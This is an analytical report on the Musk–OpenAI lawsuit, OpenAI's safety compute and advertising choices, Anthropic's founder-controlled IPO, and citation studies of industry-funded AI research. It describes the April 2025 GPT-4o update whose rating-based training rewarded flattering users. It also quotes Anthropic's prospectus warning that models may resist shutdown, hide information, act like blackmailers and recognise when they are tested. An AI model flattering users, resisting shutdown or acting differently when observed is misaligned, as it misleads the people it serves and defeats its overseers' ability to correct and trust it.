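Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, a year after founding a competitor, xAI. Two claims went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. In the first, breach of charitable trust, Musk argued that his donations had created a legal duty to develop safe AI for humanity's benefit and that the founders had broken it. In the second, unjust enrichment, he argued that they had profited at the charity's expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit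 structure and direct $150 billion in damages to charity.

Musk's best evidence was Brockman's private notes from 2017, quoted in *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). That September, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, he wrote that if they converted it three months later, "it was a lie". Brockman put no money into the for-profit company, and his stake is now worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyer also told the jury that five witnesses, including Musk, had called Altman a liar under oath (CP24, 2026). The notes show that one founder was thinking about personal gain when he considered the structure, but not how much it mattered compared with the need for capital or the founders' fear of Musk taking control.

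OpenAI replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts. One of its lawyers, Sarah Eddy, showed the jury documents in which Musk raised no objection to sums as large as $10 billion. The defence also played recorded testimony from McCauley and from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, to show that OpenAI's leadership thought it needed huge outside investment, according to The American Bazaar (2026). McCauley, who had helped to fire Altman, had little reason to favour him.

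Musk also faced legal obstacles. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that donors generally cannot sue a charity for changing course unless it deceived them when they gave, and that nonprofits may own profitable subsidiaries. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up" in 2025, when she refused to block the restructuring before trial.

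The case was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. He had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, from when he knew or should have known of the alleged wrong. A claim was too late if that was before its cut-off date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022. His lawyer argued that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 were acceptable because their returns were capped, and that only the much larger 2023 deal amounted to "stealing the charity". Microsoft's lawyer pointed to a September 2020 tweet in which Musk had already complained that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

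The jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to the verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026). They did not consider whether a trust existed or whether anyone had breached it, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI breached its mission.

Musk promised to appeal at once but had not formally appealed by August 2026, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* ("AI's lawsuit of the century is not over"). Because other parts of the case were still open, he first needed a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one on 19 May, but the judge had not issued it. The remaining claims, mainly that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, have gone to a mediator while the litigation continues. Summer headlines about an appeal concerned a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

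### The promise of computing power for alignment research

A laboratory's legal structure affects the public mainly through what the laboratory builds and studies. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". This was a fixed quantity, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company secured more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and 1,000 by 2027, the promise would cover 20 units, or 2% of the later total.

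OpenAI seems not to have delivered even the promised share of compute. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed insiders, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that it never came close to receiving the promised share. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to bring safety work closer to its other work. Altman conceded that the company had more to do.

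Revenue pressure is one plausible explanation, because ChatGPT's customers and alignment researchers needed the same scarce chips and only the customers paid for them. But training the next model also took chips, and a nonprofit racing to build AGI would have faced that choice too. The team had also lost influence after Sutskever, then a director, voted to fire Altman. Figures on how OpenAI divided its chips would help separate these causes. If long-term research on more capable models also lost chips, customer demand was probably the reason, but if only safety research did, the leadership's priorities mattered more.

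Other evidence suggests that safety work was under strain. About half of the safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, and insiders said testers had only nine days to check GPT-4o before its release that spring. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left in October, blamed AI companies' neglect of safety partly on "a misalignment between private and societal interests", which is the externality problem.

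### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon found that it praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published two explanations.

The cause was a change in how OpenAI trained the model. Developers score a model's answers and adjust it to produce more of those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer gets 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on quality alone, but if both scores count equally, it averages 6.5 and the flattering answer averages 7.5, so training favours flattery. OpenAI said that the new score had weakened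 the influence of the one that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI called the release a mistake, and much of the evidence supports that explanation. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, and it reversed the change within days. The problem also doesn't require a profit motive. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that human raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so a university that trained a chatbot on ratings could make the same error.

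But some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off, and managers released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that this version had done well in trials partly because people who used it were more likely to come back the next day. Any developer might want to know whether users return, but this matters most to a company whose income depends on them. The flattery seems more likely to have arisen by mistake, but commercial pressure was probably part of why the testers' doubts did not stop the release.

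### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called advertising "a last resort". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription, and the tests began in February. The company said the income would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits. It promised to label advertisements, to keep them from affecting answers, and not to sell conversations to advertisers. It also promised not to show advertisements to users under 18 or near topics such as mental health and politics.

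OpenAI plainly chose advertising for the revenue, and it hardly denied this. Every free answer costs the company money, and a nonprofit with as many free users would also have to cover that cost. Advertising helps cover it without charging people who cannot afford a subscription. So the decision alone does not show that OpenAI put profit above its mission.

The effect of advertising on later decisions is more worrying. Subscribers pay the same however many questions they ask, so each extra question costs OpenAI money. With advertising, an extra question can bring in more than it costs, and the company gains from longer conversations. That could reward the kind of flattery OpenAI had withdrawn the year before. OpenAI said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned over the plan, wrote in The New York Times that the first advertisements would probably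 follow the company's rules, but that the incentive to override them would grow. Outsiders could test part of this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the answers.

### Could a nonprofit have raised the money?

OpenAI's central defence is that donations could never have paid for its research. It estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times the cash it had received in gifts. Microsoft's lawyer told the jury that Microsoft alone has spent or will spend $100 billion on its commitments to OpenAI. Demand has also grown, and OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the restructuring allows the company to "keep pushing the frontier of AI".

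OpenAI's argument that it needed investors' money is convincing for frontier models but less so for AI research in general. No charity has raised comparable sums for AI, and the chips for a single large training run can cost more than all of OpenAI's donations. But the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI trains capable models on far less, and a smaller OpenAI could have studied safety on models of that size. OpenAI's leaders would answer that some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, and that a laboratory without such systems has little influence over how others build them. But their choice also added another strong competitor to the race they had feared.

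The need for capital also does not justify every concession to investors. OpenAI probably did have to remove the cap by 2025. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank had said it would cut its planned investment if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. But OpenAI did not have to end the nonprofit's control, since SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the attorneys general made OpenAI keep that control. SoftBank may have judged, as Weissman did, that the nonprofit would seldom use its powers.

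## Anthropic: founder control and the 2026 share offering

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. It has been a public benefit corporation from the start, whereas OpenAI began as a nonprofit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first certificate of incorporation, which states that the company's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest initial public offering on record. The buyers got a claim on the company's future profits but almost no say in how it is run.

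### The terms of the listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a US company must publish before it offers shares to the public. It filed an amended version with third-quarter results on 2 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Business partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting options and other shares it may still have to issue. The first public trade was at $111.50. Most earlier shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year, although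 exceptions cover about 3.6 billion shares.

### Who elects the directors

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Anthropic's five classes of shares. In the table, "general matters" are ordinary shareholder votes, including elections for any directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
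| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and are meant to have experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust chooses four directors and the founders can choose the other three, so public shareholders cannot elect anyone without the founders' agreement.

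Founder LLC votes as a majority of its members decide, so any four founders control the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders also own ordinary shares. Each has about 3.2% of Class A after the offering, which carries 1.6% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they have

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3% of the vote

Their combined 1.67 billion or so shares were worth about $139 billion at the offer price. These shares make up an eighth of the company but come with more than three-fifths of the general vote.

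The Class F share expires about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

### Who would win a dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready to sell, and its safety researchers ask for three more months of tests.

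Anthropic's structure is strongest in the version of the dispute where the founders and the trust agree to wait and investors are furious about the lost sales. Even if every other shareholder votes to release the model immediately, they lose by 38.7% to 61.3%, and they cannot replace the directors.

In another scenario, the founders want to release the model and the trust wants to wait. The board would decide. If directors vote with whoever elected them, the trust's four outvote the founders' three and the release is delayed. But directors are free to disagree with the trust, and if one of its four sides with the founders, the release goes ahead by four votes to three. The trust could replace that director and win the next vote, but by then customers might already have the model. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, except by electing directors willing to do so.

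Even a united majority on the board might not have the final say. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the staff would decide an open conflict between the founders and the trust. OpenAI's staff had similar power without any special shares when they forced the board to take Altman back in November 2023. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which may give more weight to those who care most about the mission.

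### Why most of the $80.7 billion loss was not cash

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue.

Most of that loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $10 in return for a note that converts into one share. If the share's value rises to $30, the note is worth $30 as well, and the company has to record the extra $20 as a loss even though it has paid nobody. Anthropic's value rose so quickly that this kind of revaluation accounted for $72.4 billion:

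$80.7 billion − $72.4 billion = $8.3 billion

The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was $0.7 billion. Other items made up the remaining $7.6 billion of the reported loss. Even if Anthropic had paid all its operating costs in cash, its cash loss from operations would have been about a tenth of the reported figure.

The company's bank balance confirms this. By 30 June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion over its whole history and still had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments:

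$141.1 billion − ($112.4 billion + $19.3 billion) = $9.4 billion

Anthropic had used only $9.4 billion of its backers' money in more than five years, so it cannot have lost $80.7 billion in cash in six months. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion.

The revaluation still cost the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company when the investor in the example gets a $30 share for $10. But it did not leave Anthropic short of money for salaries or chips.

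### The bill for computing power

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power put more pressure on it than the loss does. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of them in the October prospectus. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that the November amendment gives a total of $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. The figures of $400–500 billion in other reports mostly cover contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel.

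Anthropic has commitments of about $69.8 billion due in the year from October 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $67.8 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stopped growing, these payments alone would slightly exceed it. Commitments up to the end of 2030 total $447.5 billion, an average of about $105 billion a year.

Anthropic has nearly $240 billion in cash, including what it raised in November. Its third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than the quarter before, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company could afford a pause of a few months, but a pause of several years would leave it paying for chips with few new products to run on them.

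### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic tells investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company adds that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

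Nearly 100 of the prospectus's 318 pages describe risks. Anthropic writes that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not develop it responsibly, and that its own efforts may fail. It also says its models may resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways that resemble blackmail, according to the Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (Dagens PS, 2026). Anthropic says its ability to judge the models' safety is severely limited because they may recognise when it is testing them.

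These warnings are unusual, but they also protect the company. John Coffee, a securities-law scholar at Columbia Law School, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing a risk limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how worried the founders are. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

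### Slowing down alone or together

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, included a promise in September 2023 to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. The company replaced that promise in February 2026 with published goals against which it grades itself, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, said that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which is the reasoning of a lab in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The blog notes that Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $380 billion between the two policies, but does not claim that this caused the change.

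In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and wrote that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his three proposals. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, with governments involved where necessary. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company commits itself to giving evaluators this access but says that the other measures have to apply across the industry.

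Even if rival AI companies wanted to slow down together, an agreement to do so might be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, explains that US courts could treat such a deal as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so the companies would probably need the government's help. This supports Anthropic's argument for regulation, but it does not explain why the company could not slow down on its own.

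Anthropic has since slowed down without waiting for its rivals, though only to a limited extent. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said six weeks is "substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic makes short delays alone, but it wants rivals bound by the same rules before it accepts a general slowdown.

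Anthropic had already told investors in the October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company can check the original start date or judge when the work is good enough to resume, but believes the delay is real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models followed ten days before the listing. Anthropic said its call for a slower pace mainly concerned future models that could fully automate AI research.

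Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day the delay was announced. Funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Do safer models sell better?

If customers prefer safe models, a company can pursue profit and safety together. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Anthropic tells investors that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" and that the market will reward trustworthy AI. Amodei hopes this will start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices because customers and recruits ask for them.

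Some of this is plausible, since a bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its files or invent figures. By September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, compared with about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A reputation for caution evidently did not stop the company from growing. But caution may not have caused the growth, because Claude was also among the most capable models. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly on stronger models from OpenAI, which suggests that many customers switch to whichever model performs best.

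The argument is weakest when the harm falls on people other than the customer. Customers will pay for tests that protect them from a model's mistakes, but they have little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

Customers also have trouble telling how safe a model is. They soon notice if it makes mistakes in their work, but they cannot easily find out whether the model would help a terrorist or deceive its developers. If Anthropic cannot fully judge this itself, its customers have little chance of doing so. A competitor could then win the same business by appearing equally careful.

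Safety work also takes time, and Anthropic relies on new models for revenue. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious rivals, and that the return on its safety work is uncertain. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety and capability always reinforce each other.

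Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that when Anthropic tries to stay at the front to set an example, it pushes others to build more powerful systems faster as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks it could set the same example from second place. Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He says, for instance, that it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

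### The case for founder control and the case against

Defenders of founder control argue that without it, shareholders unhappy with a costly delay could elect directors who would end the delay, or sell the company to a buyer who cared less about its safety mission. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone holds most of the power. At Anthropic, Amodei needs the support of at least three other founders to control the Class F vote. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised after the listing that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure".

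Critics reply that this protection depends on the founders staying committed to the mission. Michael Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, recalls that Google went public with the motto "Don't be evil" and a few years later paid a record civil penalty over users' privacy. He also says it is unclear what would happen if the trust's directors tried to overrule the founders. Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

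Shareholders sometimes push for less risk, though the defence also assumes that they always push for more. At Meta, activist shareholders spent years trying to raise concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and management resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion over such concerns. If Anthropic's founders became careless, its shareholders could not force them to change course.

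The trust is the main check on the founders, and its four board seats give it more power than an advisory committee. But because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its independence rules. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

Outside evaluators could be another check, though critics question their independence too. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, points out that Open Philanthropy has helped fund METR, the nonprofit that recently assessed how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five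 years. These ties do not show that anyone has softened a finding, but evaluators chosen and paid by a regulator would be easier to trust.

### Competition and the need for revenue

Founder control limits what shareholders can demand, but not what customers or rivals can do. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending at any time, and the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of customers' spending, so for now many developers are willing to pay more for Claude.

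The share price matters to the founders as well. Each owns shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although they have pledged to give 80% of their wealth in the company to charity. Employees receive part of their pay in shares, so some could leave for competitors if the price fell for a long time.

Anthropic will probably need to raise more money. At $83 a share, it could raise $50 billion by issuing about 600 million new shares, but at $40 it would need to issue 1.25 billion shares. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the vote in either case, but every existing shareholder, including the founders, would own a smaller part of the company.

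## Industry-funded and academic papers: what citation studies find

AlphaFold, OpenAI and Anthropic are single cases. To look for more general effects of company involvement, several research groups have compared large numbers of AI papers. Most of these groups count citations, the references that later papers make to an earlier one. A citation shows that another researcher had some use for a paper, if only to disagree with it, but not that the paper is right or that it helped anyone outside the field.

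In the *Science* article discussed earlier, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued that modern AI research depends on computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, and that companies increasingly dominate all three. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that they expected consumers to benefit from the investment but feared that public-interest alternatives to important AI tools would become scarce. Their figures showed how much of the field companies had come to occupy, but it is harder to measure whether company money changes the research itself.

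### How many papers companies pay for

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) classifies papers by who funded them, whereas most studies classify them by their authors' employers. The team collected 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with funding data from Scopus, a database that takes this information mainly from acknowledgements. These papers and the works connected to them by citations named 78,333 funders. One person checked the most frequent names by hand, and software compared the rest with the companies on the resulting list. The team classed 3,136 names as industry.

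Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10%, governments and nonprofits funded 51%, and the rest listed no funder.

Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that the share fell after 2020 because companies were cutting costs and releasing more work outside conferences. Meta, for example, posted its report on the Llama model online without submitting it to a conference. This explanation is plausible, but the data leave out NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, because the team could not find it in its version of Scopus. If company-funded researchers had sent more of their papers to NeurIPS, the share would have appeared to fall. The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they miss the large rise in AI investment since then.

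Company involvement looks much lower when measured by funding acknowledgements than by authors' employers. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, about 11% of the papers acknowledged company funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of NLP papers had at least one author with an industry affiliation. The two studies cover different periods and conferences, and they also count different things. A university team with a Google grant counts as industry-funded even if none of its members work for Google. A paper by Google's own staff may count as unfunded, because employees have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder. The unfunded group therefore probably includes some company research.

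### How often other researchers cite them

Industry-funded papers attract more citations than the others:

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Government or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None named | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of industry-funded papers achieved high citation rates, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages exaggerate the gap. They appear to come from the h5-index, which is the largest number h such that h papers in a group have at least h citations each. Dividing each group's index by its number of papers gives the published figures:

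industry: 570 / 4,801 ≈ 12%

government or nonprofit: 893 / 25,190 ≈ 4%

none named: 380 / 19,820 ≈ 2%

So a paper needs 570 citations to count as highly cited in the first group, 893 in the second and 380 in the third.

The calculation also favours small groups. If five papers have 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations, three of them have at least three citations, so h is 3, or 60% of the group. Adding a second paper at each level leaves the median at three citations and raises h to 4, but that is only 40% of the ten papers. The study has more than five times as many publicly funded papers as industry-funded ones, so part of the difference between 12% and 4% would appear even if both kinds were cited equally often. The medians are not skewed by group size in this way, and they suggest that a typical industry-funded paper gets about twice as many citations as a publicly funded one.

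Even so, funding is a poor guide to how any particular paper will do. The team found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and took this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual way to get that share is to square the correlation:

0.133² ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

To follow changes over time, the team devised the Citation Preference Ratio (CPR), which compares the citations a group receives with the number it would get if citations were spread evenly over all papers:

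CPR = citations to the group / (all citations × the group's share of papers)

Suppose companies funded 100 of 1,000 papers, and AI researchers cited the set 20,000 times in total. An even spread would give the industry-funded papers 10% of those citations, or 2,000. If they received 2,600, their CPR would be 2,600 / 2,000 = 1.3. A CPR above 1 means researchers cite a group's papers more than its share of all papers would suggest.

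The ratio for industry-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021. The ratio for unfunded papers was even higher until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their low averages in the table. One reason may be that the ratio counts only citations from AI papers. It also does not adjust for a paper's subject, age or authors, so a high value does not show that researchers prefer a paper because a company funded it.

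The study's title also refers to the "greater insularity" of industry-funded work, meaning that its authors tend to cite one another. The evidence for this is thin. In 2022, about 15% of the references in industry-funded papers went to other industry-funded papers. The team reports that this is about 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups, which is the gap that would result if the other two groups had each sent 12% of their references to industry-funded work. Papers in the other two groups favour their own kind more strongly. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references going to industry-funded work grew by roughly 40% in every group, including the publicly funded one, so interest in this work was spreading well beyond the people whom companies paid.

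Industry-funded papers also cite slightly newer work. Their average reference is 4.79 years old, compared with 4.92 years in papers with other funding, a gap of about seven weeks. With so many papers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

### Attention and disruption

A paper can attract many citations without changing what researchers do next. Two students at the University of Hong Kong tried to separate these kinds of impact in a final-year project. Chow and Poon, in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, examined 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. They measured visibility by counting a paper's citations in its first five years. For disruption they used an index that depends on whether later researchers still cite the older work on which a paper was built:

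disruption index = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. In the invented example below, papers X and Y each build on one older paper.

| | Cite the new paper only (a) | Cite both (b) | Cite the older paper only (c) | Total citations | Disruption index |
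|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper X | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | (3 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.33 |
| Paper Y | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | (2 − 6) / 10 = −0.40 |

Paper Y has twice as many citations as Paper X, but most researchers who cite Paper Y still use the older paper. Paper X has largely replaced its predecessor for the few who use it.

Chow and Poon ranked papers against others from the same year and estimated each kind of team's chance of reaching the top tenth:

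| Authors | Chance of reaching the top 10% for citations | Chance of reaching the top 10% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Academic and industry | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Industry only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

Industry papers were about twice as likely as academic ones to be among the most cited, but about a quarter less likely to be among the most disruptive. The students present both results as associations and warn that the disruption index does not directly measure quality, novelty or value to society.

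Another weakness of the index is that it can score rarely cited papers too highly. Suppose a paper has one citation, and no later paper cites any of its references. It scores (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value. Academic papers receive fewer citations on average, so part of their lead may come from such papers.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite on disruption. Among the conference papers it studied, published from 1995 to 2020, industry papers scored 42% higher than academic ones on average. Both findings could be correct. A few extraordinary company papers, such as Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer (the design behind today's language models), could raise industry's average while academics reached the top tenth more often. The two studies also cover different kinds of publication.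 Because the results depend so much on the sample and the method, they do not establish which sector is more disruptive.

Academic papers score higher on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual a paper's combination of references is. A paper that applies Bayesian statistics and neural networks to chest X-rays scores high because few authors cite those literatures together. In 2020, the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper. Academic papers still scored higher after adjustments for field, team size and the authors' seniority.

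Papers written jointly by academics and company researchers mostly resembled industry papers, which were cited often but were less novel. But this depended on who led the work. In AI, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author usually supervises it. Joint papers drew the most citations when both worked for companies, and were more novel when both were academics. Whether a company leads a project may therefore matter more than whether it participates.

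Liang and colleagues also describe an "industry bubble", in which company teams cite other company teams more than expected from their numbers. Gnewuch and colleagues found, by contrast, that industry-funded papers tend to cite their own group less than other papers cite theirs. The results probably differ because Liang and colleagues sorted papers by employer, while Gnewuch and colleagues sorted them by funder. Company employees share colleagues, tools and internal projects, while professors with company grants still work among other academics.

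### The same researcher in two jobs

Companies hire many of the most successful researchers, which could account for much of industry's advantage in citations. When Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, seniority, year and field, the gap between industry and academic teams shrank by about 30% on a logarithmic scale.

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) went further by comparing papers by the same researcher. Papers with company involvement at top AI conferences received an average of 115 citations in five years, compared with 38 for papers without it. For the same-researcher comparison, Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who had held university and company posts at the same time. One was Joelle Pineau, a McGill University professor who also worked for Facebook. In 2018 she published a paper on the reliability of reinforcement learning with company colleagues, and others with university colleagues,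 including one on controlling a smart wheelchair.

Suppose a professor writes two papers in one year, one with university colleagues that gets 20 citations and one with company colleagues that gets 26. The professor's talent and reputation are the same for both, so neither can explain the 30% difference. Yue made this kind of comparison across tens of thousands of papers and adjusted for the co-authors' experience, the university and the usual number of citations in each field.

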